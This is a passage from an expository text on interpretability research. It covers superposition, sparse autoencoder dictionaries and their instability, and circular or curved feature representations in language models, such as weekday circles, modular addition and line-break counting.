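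Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found a more quantitative match in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained a version of the toy model in which some features were much more common than others, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. For a wide range of feature frequencies, the error under strong superposition was roughly proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the width of the middle layer. This is because many directions spread evenly through *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the overlap.

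They then examined four families of open language models, which have to represent more than 50,000 tokens with at most a few thousand numbers. The directions for the tokens overlapped as expected under strong superposition, and the models' error fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. Shi and colleagues note that they treated each token as a feature and examined only the model's final regression, so they can't say what the middle layers store. The fall in error could also have other explanations.

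For middle layers, researchers need some estimate of how many features there are. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes one based on the latents of a sparse autoencoder. If *p*ᵢ is latent *i*'s share of the total activity,

effective features = e^(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

and dividing by the number of units gives the degree of superposition. Four equally active latents count as 4 effective features. If one of the four has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2. The measure thus reflects how evenly the latents are used as well as how many there are, and it depends on how well the autoencoder has recovered the features.

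The choice of measure affects the conclusions. Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure and found evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition in an image classifier. Shi and colleagues used the effective-features measure and report that adversarial training can increase the number of features when the task is simple for the size of the network, but reduces it when the task is hard or the network is small.

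People often conflate the claim that a layer stores features as a sum of directions with the claim that a linear probe can read them back. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the two require different widths. If at most *k* of *N* possible features are active at once, a layer needs on the order of *k* log(*N*/*k*) units when any method of reading is allowed, but close to *k*² log *N* when one fixed set of linear probes has to work for every input. Doubling the number of features active at once therefore roughly doubles the width needed in the first case and quadruples it in the second. In both cases the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the width, so limited capacity is not a reason to doubt superposition. However, the proof is about the best possible arrangement of features, which training might not find.

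Garg and colleagues also show that a feature can have two different directions, one that the network adds to the layer and another that a probe uses to read it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), which overlap considerably. The probes (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" still read each feature perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the direction the other feature adds.

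Overlap also makes circuits harder to study. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, discuss weights that seem to connect two features but are a by-product of superposition. They regard these weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general. Tracing the features active on a single prompt, as in the Dallas example, avoids much of the problem, which they give as their main reason for studying graphs of single prompts.

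## Sparse autoencoders: a list of candidate features for a language model

In the toy model of superposition, the experimenters knew the features because they had supplied them. Researchers who study a real language model have only its activations. If these are sums of overlapping directions, they have to work out the directions and how strongly each one is present for a given token. They can try to estimate both with a sparse autoencoder, which produces a list of latents that are candidates for the model's features.

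Barez and colleagues recount that neuroscientists in the 1990s used the underlying method to break natural images down into basic patterns, only a few per image, and found a surprising match between these patterns and the activity of cells in the visual cortex. The older methods search for the best combination of patterns separately for every input, which takes too long for billions of tokens. An autoencoder instead learns a formula that estimates the combination in one step.

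### Encoder, decoder and penalty

Let *h* be the activations of one layer for one token. The *encoder* computes the activation of each latent in the same way as an ordinary hidden unit:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU( *e*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ )

The *decoder* then tries to rebuild *h* by adding up the latents' directions:

*h*′ = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, scaled to length 1, and *c* is a constant. Over a large amount of text, training adjusts *e*, *b*, *d* and *c* to minimise the average of

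(squared distance between *h* and *h*′) + λ · Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first part of the loss measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for each active latent in proportion to its activation. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents for every token, and individual latents might not represent anything in particular.

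Suppose a layer has two units and three latents, the latents' directions form the triangle from the toy model, and *h* = (0.9, 0.1). If the encoder uses the same three directions with a bias of −0.1, and *c* is zero, the first latent's activation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The sums for the other two are negative, so the ReLU turns them into 0. The decoder produces (0.8, 0), so the squared error is 0.02. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.16 and the total is 0.18.

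An activation of 0.9 would rebuild *h* more closely, but the total would be 0.19. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder understate how strongly a property is present, a fault called shrinkage. Two newer designs avoid it. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations for each token. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and leaves any activation above the threshold unchanged.

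### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Until 2024, researchers had mostly tried the method on small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

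The full list of latents is called a dictionary. Larger dictionaries contained more specific latents, but also many "dead" ones, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

A latent has no label when training ends. To label it, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, and a person or another language model describes what those passages have in common. For one latent in the largest dictionary, the description was "the Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it fits the text cleanly). The description fit the text well when the latent activated strongly. The latent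 also activated on descriptions of the bridge in several other languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

The study acknowledges that weaker activations were less specific and included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, but points out that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the study, objects that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates this one has nothing to do with the bridge. The ratings also show only whether text that activates the latent fits the label, not whether the latent responds to all the text that fits, which the researchers found much harder to measure.

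The next test is to intervene on the latent. When the researchers fixed the bridge latent at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's public announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, says the model's responses started to focus on the bridge. This shows that the direction can push the output towards the bridge. It is weaker evidence of what the latent does in ordinary use, because the model never produces an activation that large by itself.

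A latent for errors in computer code provides better evidence. It responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Setting the latent to three times its maximum made the model predict an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. Both effects fit the label, and few people would have thought to test for a single direction that covers all these errors.

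Most of the latents also did not duplicate single hidden units. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in any earlier layer.

### Choosing the width of the dictionary

An analyst who trains a sparse autoencoder still makes choices in advance, though they don't write the individual terms as they would in logistic regression. They set the number of latents (the dictionary's width), decide how many can be active at once and pick the text to train on. They also assume that every feature is a direction and that the layer adds these directions together. These choices and assumptions all affect which latents the autoencoder learns.

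Width largely determines how rare a property can be and still get its own latent. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for several hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had about an even chance of having one when its frequency in the text was slightly below 1 / (number of live latents). By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents for an even chance. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

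An autoencoder can keep information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, though someone searching the dictionary for a New York City latent would not find one.

When a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, as happened with San Francisco, researchers call it *feature splitting*. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for the word "bank". It might split into one latent for investment banks and one for river banks, which is an improvement, but it could also split badly, into latents that respond to the word regardless of its meaning.

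*Feature absorption* is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on a label. Chanin and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, describe a latent for words that start with S. It is inactive on "short" because a separate latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Someone who examined the first latent's strongest examples would see only words starting with S and have no reason to suspect the exception.

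This kind of arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and an input has both at strength 1. Two latents, one for each, would rebuild the activation with a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent, pointing halfway between the two directions, would rebuild it equally well at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a narrow dictionary might have six latents, one per colour and one per shape, while a wider one could lower the penalty by having nine, one for each combination.

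### Latents that combine and decompose

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any width gives the complete list of basic features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The squared error fell from 2.72 in the narrowest to 1.14 in the widest and was still falling at the largest width, so it did not indicate a width at which the list was complete.

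They then added latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one, one at a time. A drop in error meant that the new latent carried information the narrower dictionary lacked, and a rise meant that it duplicated something already there. Both happened often. The narrower dictionaries were therefore incomplete. For example, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the narrowest.

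The wider dictionaries had a different problem. Some of their latents resembled several latents from a narrower dictionary at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. To test whether such latents could be broken into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the direction of each latent in a 49,152-latent dictionary from a shorter list of 2,304 entries. It used about four entries per latent. It rebuilt the Albert Einstein latent from entries for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E.

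Another language model, shown only the descriptions of the parts, picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are therefore informative, but they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain more than its parts. A wide dictionary captures things that a narrow one leaves out, but it also includes compounds, so Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and pick the one that suits the task.

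### Training again from a different start

Two analysts who write the same terms into a logistic regression and use the same data will get the same equation. Two autoencoders of the same width with the same training data can end up with different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both led to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. (Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so this is not a demand for identical latents.)

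By this standard, the pair trained on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. A pair trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each one appeared in none of the others. Some unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder would not have known about the first latent.

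Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent from one run reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 10% of latents reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, while 52% reappeared in at least 95% of them.

On average, two of these runs share about 75% of their latents, a figure that can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%. The matching rule probably explains part of the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, not encoder weights. Both groups found that pairing the latents one to one made little difference, so that doesn't explain the gap.

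Width probably matters as well. Paulo and Belrose used wider dictionaries and found that the overlap shrank as they added latents. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same effect in one layer of Pythia, where quadrupling the dictionary's width raised the share of latents that almost never reappeared from 6% to 47%. In the same layer of GPT-2, however, width had little effect. The two studies also used different models and different places within them. Training time can't explain the gap, because longer training increases the overlap and Paulo and Belrose trained for longer.

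The way the autoencoder enforces sparsity also makes a large difference. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 with 16,384 latents:

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
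| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The oldest design is the most stable but the least accurate. More training improves stability up to a point. In the main TopK set-up, the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

### What the unstable latents are

Unstable latents might be noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones and had more superficial labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable latents' descriptions and 11% of the stable ones', while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable latents' descriptions and 32% of the stable ones'. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one responded to "no longer" and similar negations.

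The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable ones being rarely active. Switching off the unstable latents still worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than switching off the stable ones. But these effects were averaged over ordinary text, so a latent that matters only in rare situations would hardly change the result.

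The unstable latents were more consistent across runs as a group than individually. In each run, their directions lay mostly within one part of the layer's space, and that part closely matched from run to run. Different sets of directions can cover the same part of a space, just as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes. A logistic regression trained on one run to identify unstable latents by their directions worked almost as well on another run.

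These shared regions are large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spanned the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. Two regions that large would overlap a good deal by chance.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this pattern could arise. They generated activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 spread through the whole space and 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane up differently. This is enough to produce unstable latents, but those in GPT-2 may have a different cause, such as properties that lie along curves, which different sets of directions can approximate equally well.

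### Readable latents from an untrained network

A good label does not by itself show that the network learned the feature, because autoencoders also produce readable latents from untrained networks. Heap and colleagues found this in 2025 using transformers with random weights. Automatic labelling gave plausible descriptions of the latents, and the usual scores were similar for random and trained transformers.

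Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control with GPT-2. Latents from the version with random weights could still score highly when another model used their descriptions to predict where they would be active. A likely reason is that even random weights turn each word into a distinctive pattern of activations, so a latent can respond to the word "tank" without the network having learned anything about tanks. Alain and Bengio's probes succeeded on an untrained network for a similar reason, since the readable structure in both cases comes from the input.

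Stability did distinguish the two networks. Many latents in the trained GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run across a wide range of similarity thresholds, while hardly any did in the random network. Anyone who claims that a latent reflects what a model has learned should therefore report how often it reappears as well as how well its label fits.

### Latents against ordinary probes

A practical way to test a dictionary is to use its latents as terms in a regression. If an autoencoder has found the model's features, a logistic regression on its latents should predict properties of the input at least as well as a linear probe on the raw activations. In 2025, Kantamneni et al. and a team at Google DeepMind each made this comparison and found that the linear probe matched or beat the regression on latents.

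This is not very surprising, because the encoder computes the latents from the activations, so they can't contain any information that the activations lack, and they usually lose some. If one latent matches the property exactly, the regression needs only a single weight, which should help when there are few labelled examples. But the dictionary may have no such latent, as with the missing London boroughs, or absorption may keep the latent from activating on some examples that have the property. Unlike a probe's direction, which is trained to fit the property, an autoencoder's directions are trained to reconstruct activations in general.

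The result counts against using latents to detect properties that researchers can already label. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues likewise recommend probes and other supervised methods when the concept is known, and autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts.

### Discovery, editing and steering

Defenders of the method mostly argue that it helps researchers discover candidate features. Leask and colleagues criticize autoencoders but think they may remain useful even if no dictionary is the right one. Lindsey and colleagues built their graph of the Dallas prompt with latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder, and could test the Texas step only because the dictionary included it as a candidate.

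That application has its own limits. According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers ran an 18-layer model entirely on a transcoder's approximations, its most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for a single prompt by adding corrections and copying the original attention patterns, but the latents then account for only part of the computation. Training also takes a lot of computing time, about 3,800 hours on a high-end chip for a full set of transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters. Few studies have used them so far.

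*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models store facts, found that latents had more influence than single hidden units on whether a model expressed a fact. Latents' activations also differed more between related and unrelated facts, and editing latents erased private information more effectively. These results support the original reason for looking beyond single units, but they don't show how latents compare with probes, which also use directions.

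Steering has proved less reliable than the Golden Gate Bridge example suggests. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main experiments from *Scaling Monosemanticity* with publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They could extract latents and steer the model with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing latents with similar themes. They concluded that the method produces compelling demonstrations in selected cases but is often not reliable enough for safety work.

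Barez and colleagues suggest a more careful test than looking for a striking change in the output. They propose checking whether removing a latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether other concepts stay unaffected. A latent for coffee that also made the model write about tea would fail the last check.

### Attempts at more stable dictionaries

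Newer designs mostly aim for a smaller error with the same number of active latents. Barez and colleagues warn that such gains don't reliably make the latents more useful for other tasks. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible latents. Some researchers therefore aim for stability directly.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling the latents from many separately trained autoencoders, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often and training the result briefly. The new dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. Its average labelling score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but it did slightly worse on two other standard tests. During the final training, some latents drifted towards directions that reappear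 less often, which suggests that the unstable directions help to rebuild the activations. The method requires training several autoencoders to get one.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the design instead. They proved that even a perfectly stable dictionary isn't enough to determine which latents are active, because the same activation can be a sum of different latents. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The activation (1, 0.5) equals 1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1), and also roughly 1.06 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.35 × (0.71, −0.71). Both sums use two latents and rebuild the activation almost exactly, so two autoencoders could share this dictionary and still represent the activation with different latents.

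The ambiguity shrinks when latents that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions, and Nelson and colleagues give a condition of this kind under which separate runs must nearly agree. Their version also lets a latent's activation be negative, so one latent can represent both a property and its opposite. It had lower error and was more stable than a standard TopK autoencoder. But stability is only a minimum requirement, since nobody has a list of the true features to compare a dictionary with.

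Other researchers adapt the language model to the dictionary. In work from 2026 that Barez and colleagues describe, Miller and colleagues trained a language model and an autoencoder together while forcing the latents' directions to be perpendicular, so that each activation has only one description in terms of latents. However, the dictionary describes the retrained model, which may work differently from the one people wanted to understand.

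## Days of the week and line breaks: features that form curves

A sparse autoencoder represents each property as a direction with a strength. This suits a property that a text can have more or less of, such as positive sentiment, but not the days of the week, which form a cycle.

If a network stored the day as a number along one direction, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, then Sunday and Monday would be further apart than any other two days, even though they are next to each other in the week. Moving to the next day would mean adding 1, except on Sunday, when it would mean subtracting 6. Spacing the days differently wouldn't remove this exception, because no rule that multiplies by one fixed number and adds another can take every day to the next and Sunday back to Monday. The network could instead give each day its own direction, perpendicular to the others, but those directions wouldn't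 encode which days are close together.

A circle solves the problem with two numbers. If Monday is day 0, the position of day *n* is

( cos(2π*n*/7), sin(2π*n*/7) )

This puts Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), exactly as far from Monday as Tuesday is. Adding a fixed number of days rotates every point by the same angle. For two days the angle is about 103 degrees, and the new coordinates are

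*x*′ = −0.22*x* − 0.97*y*  and  *y*′ = 0.97*x* − 0.22*y*

For Sunday, these formulas give (0.62, 0.77), which is Tuesday's position apart from rounding. Both formulas are weighted sums, so the same weights work for all seven days.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for such shapes. They allow a feature to consist of several numbers if it is *irreducible*, meaning that no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and separate numbers for each breed of dog are an example of parts that are never active together. A circle can't be split in either way because its coordinates depend on each other (*y* has to be 0 when *x* is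 1) and both are usually active.

Engels and colleagues expected an autoencoder to cover a circle with many latents, because if it used only two, one per coordinate, both would have to be active for almost every day, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, one group produced the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months and a third the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers could not tell whether they found few other examples they could interpret because of their method or because the models contain few.

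They then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. Of the 144 month questions, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, so a model can have a circular feature without being able to calculate with it.

To test whether the two larger models used their circles, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that read the starting day's coordinates from the activations. They replaced these coordinates with another day's and set the rest of the layer to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about that day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

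The interventions show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they then compute the answer by rotation. Engels and colleagues took the results as evidence for a broader claim, that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

### A small network that adds by rotating

A much smaller network does seem to work by rotation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 20 gives 7.

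The trained network places each number *a* on several circles, at the angle *ωa*, where *ω* is a whole multiple *k* of 360/113 degrees. Five values of *k* mattered: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add two numbers, the network has to find the position for the sum of two angles, which it can do with the identity

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

and a similar one for the sine. For angles of 30 and 60 degrees, the right side is 0.87 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.87 = 0, the cosine of 90 degrees. The output weights then score each possible answer *c* by cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

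One circle would not be enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost 1, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores about −0.99. Only the right answer scores highly on all five circles. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the error rose sharply. When they kept only those five, the error fell by 70%.

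The identity needs products such as cos *a* × cos *b*, but a hidden unit can't directly multiply two inputs. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products could be read from the middle layer's 512 hidden units, but didn't explain how the units produced them. One of the researchers later guessed that the units multiply by taking the difference of two squares, each approximated with straight-line segments.

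Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, arrived at a different explanation. They studied a close relative of the original network, which used 59 instead of 113 and gave both numbers equal attention. That network averages the two points on each circle. The average lies halfway between them (or directly opposite), at the angle *ω*(*a* + *b*)/2, so the middle layer has to double the angle. Each hidden unit has an angle of its own, *φ*, which shifts its input, and its output weights are shifted by 2*φ*. Multiplying its activation by its output weight gives the height of a curve at *φ*, and adding up the units approximates the area under that curve, like a row of thin rectangles:

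∫ ReLU( cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*) ) · cos(*ωc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The integral runs over a full turn, and the right side is the earlier score multiplied by a constant. In the main network, the sum over units differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks and found the same pattern in most of them.

They also explained how the network gets the right answer when two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle, even though their average falls near the centre and leaves almost no signal. The hidden units respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one, which contributes most to the right answer in these cases.

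These explanations disagree about what the middle layer's features are. If the layer multiplies, each product could naturally be considered a feature. If it computes an area, a single unit is just one rectangle and has no meaning by itself. The networks were not identical, so the integral may not describe the original one exactly. Still, getting from the circles to a tested account of the hidden units took nearly two years, even though the network computes only a single sum and is small enough to test on every possible input.

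### Six months after August

Llama 3.1 8B also has circles for days and months, but it doesn't seem to calculate by rotating them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, and later converts 14 into February.

Their best evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of layer 18 from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it output February. The model often gets long offsets wrong, such as twenty months after October. Even then, the copied activations produced the correct sum, 30 in this case, in 63% of trials, which shows that the model had added correctly but failed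 to convert the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues found that 28 hidden units, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, account for most of that layer's part in the addition. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. These units use circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, which suit decimal numbers. The researchers could not find a weekday or month circle for the answer at the point where the model combines the two inputs. One appeared only several layers later.

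This fits the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day before the model had used it. The model represents the input on one circle and eventually represents the answer on another, but it does the arithmetic in between elsewhere. The study tested only one model, and only on questions about moving forwards in time.

### When to break a line

In another case, researchers did find a model computing with the curve itself. Much of the text that language models train on has lines of limited width, so a model has to predict where each line ends. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which doesn't include their lengths in characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the likely next word is "aluminum",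 which would add ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. The word doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break.

A linear regression on the activations explained 98.5% of the variance in the number of characters so far, but the model doesn't store the count along just one direction. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, a little like a spiral staircase, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. Such a shape is called a *manifold*, which is a curved, low-dimensional surface or line on which the activations for one kind of property lie.

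Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, placing 150 distinguishable counts along a straight line would require either very large activations at the far end or very small gaps between neighbours. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width. Each layer's attention heads make such comparisons by transforming two sets of activations with fixed weights and taking their dot product. If the count and the width each lay along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to count times width, which doesn't peak when the line is nearly full.

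On a curve, the head can rotate one quantity relative to the other. In a simplified version, put a length of *n* characters at an angle of 2*n* degrees on a circle. If the head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees, the dot product for count *i* and width *k* is

cos( 2(*k* − *i*) − 10 degrees )

which is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. The researchers found several attention heads that do something similar with the real curve, each with a different offset. One alone would respond much the same to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but together they can tell these apart.

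In its late layers, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

The interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions from one early layer greatly worsened predictions only where the text had a line break. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also created the equivalent of an optical illusion. In files that record changes to computer code, "@@" can mark where to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary prompt diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs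 they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that were very disruptive mostly came from code.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes alone and made little progress, partly because they were probing for the wrong quantities. Sparse latents then led them to the curve. Ten of the latents were for the character count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters. These ten latents describe the curve fairly accurately, but the researchers argue that an explanation made only of such pieces carries a "complexity tax" because it lists many separate interactions where one rotation would be enough.

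### Capturing a curve or tiling it

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turned this picture into a general model. They treat an activation as a sum with one point from each active manifold:

*h* = (a point on the manifold for days) + (a point on the manifold for colours) + …

The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray from zero.

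An autoencoder can represent a curve in two ways. It *captures* the curve if a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on it. Ideally, two latents would be enough for a circle, since a circle lies in a plane, and their activations would vary smoothly from day to day. The autoencoder *tiles* the curve if different latents cover different stretches, such as one for Monday and another for Tuesday. Latents that tile a curve are easier to label than latents that capture it. For example, a latent for the horizontal coordinate of the weekday circle would be strongest on Monday, fairly strong on Sunday and Tuesday, and weakest on Thursday and Friday. Someone reading its top examples could easily mistake it for a Monday latent.

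To see which happens, Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and varied how many could be active at once. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when about four latents could be active. With fewer, they split the manifolds among unrelated groups of latents. When more could be active, many redundant latents were active for each point, and no small group was enough to rebuild the manifold, a result the researchers call *dilution*.

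They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has curved representations of days, colours, temperatures and years. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents, even when there were many more latents than dimensions in each manifold, which indicates dilution. Most of the autoencoders had some latents that tracked the last digit of the year, becoming active once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

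Bhalla and colleagues say this explains several known weaknesses of autoencoders. Latents may differ between training runs because an autoencoder can tile the same curve in many equally good ways. Steering with one latent may work poorly because it moves the activations in a straight line, off the curve. A label for one latent may mislead because only the whole group has a clear meaning.

This is a plausible cause of unstable latents, but we can't tell from the argument how much of the measured instability comes from curves. The unstable GPT-2 latent for words starting with "Tro", for example, doesn't seem to be part of any obvious curve. Latents that divide up a curve can also be stable. In the line-break study, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, perhaps because the start of the line fixes where the first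 range begins. The way dictionaries divide a curve may therefore be more stable when the curve has a natural starting point.

When a curve is spread over many latents, researchers need a way to find those latents. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but latents that cover distant parts of a curve may point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. In a small test with three known manifolds, this separated the groups more cleanly. It also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

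### Testing the space between the days

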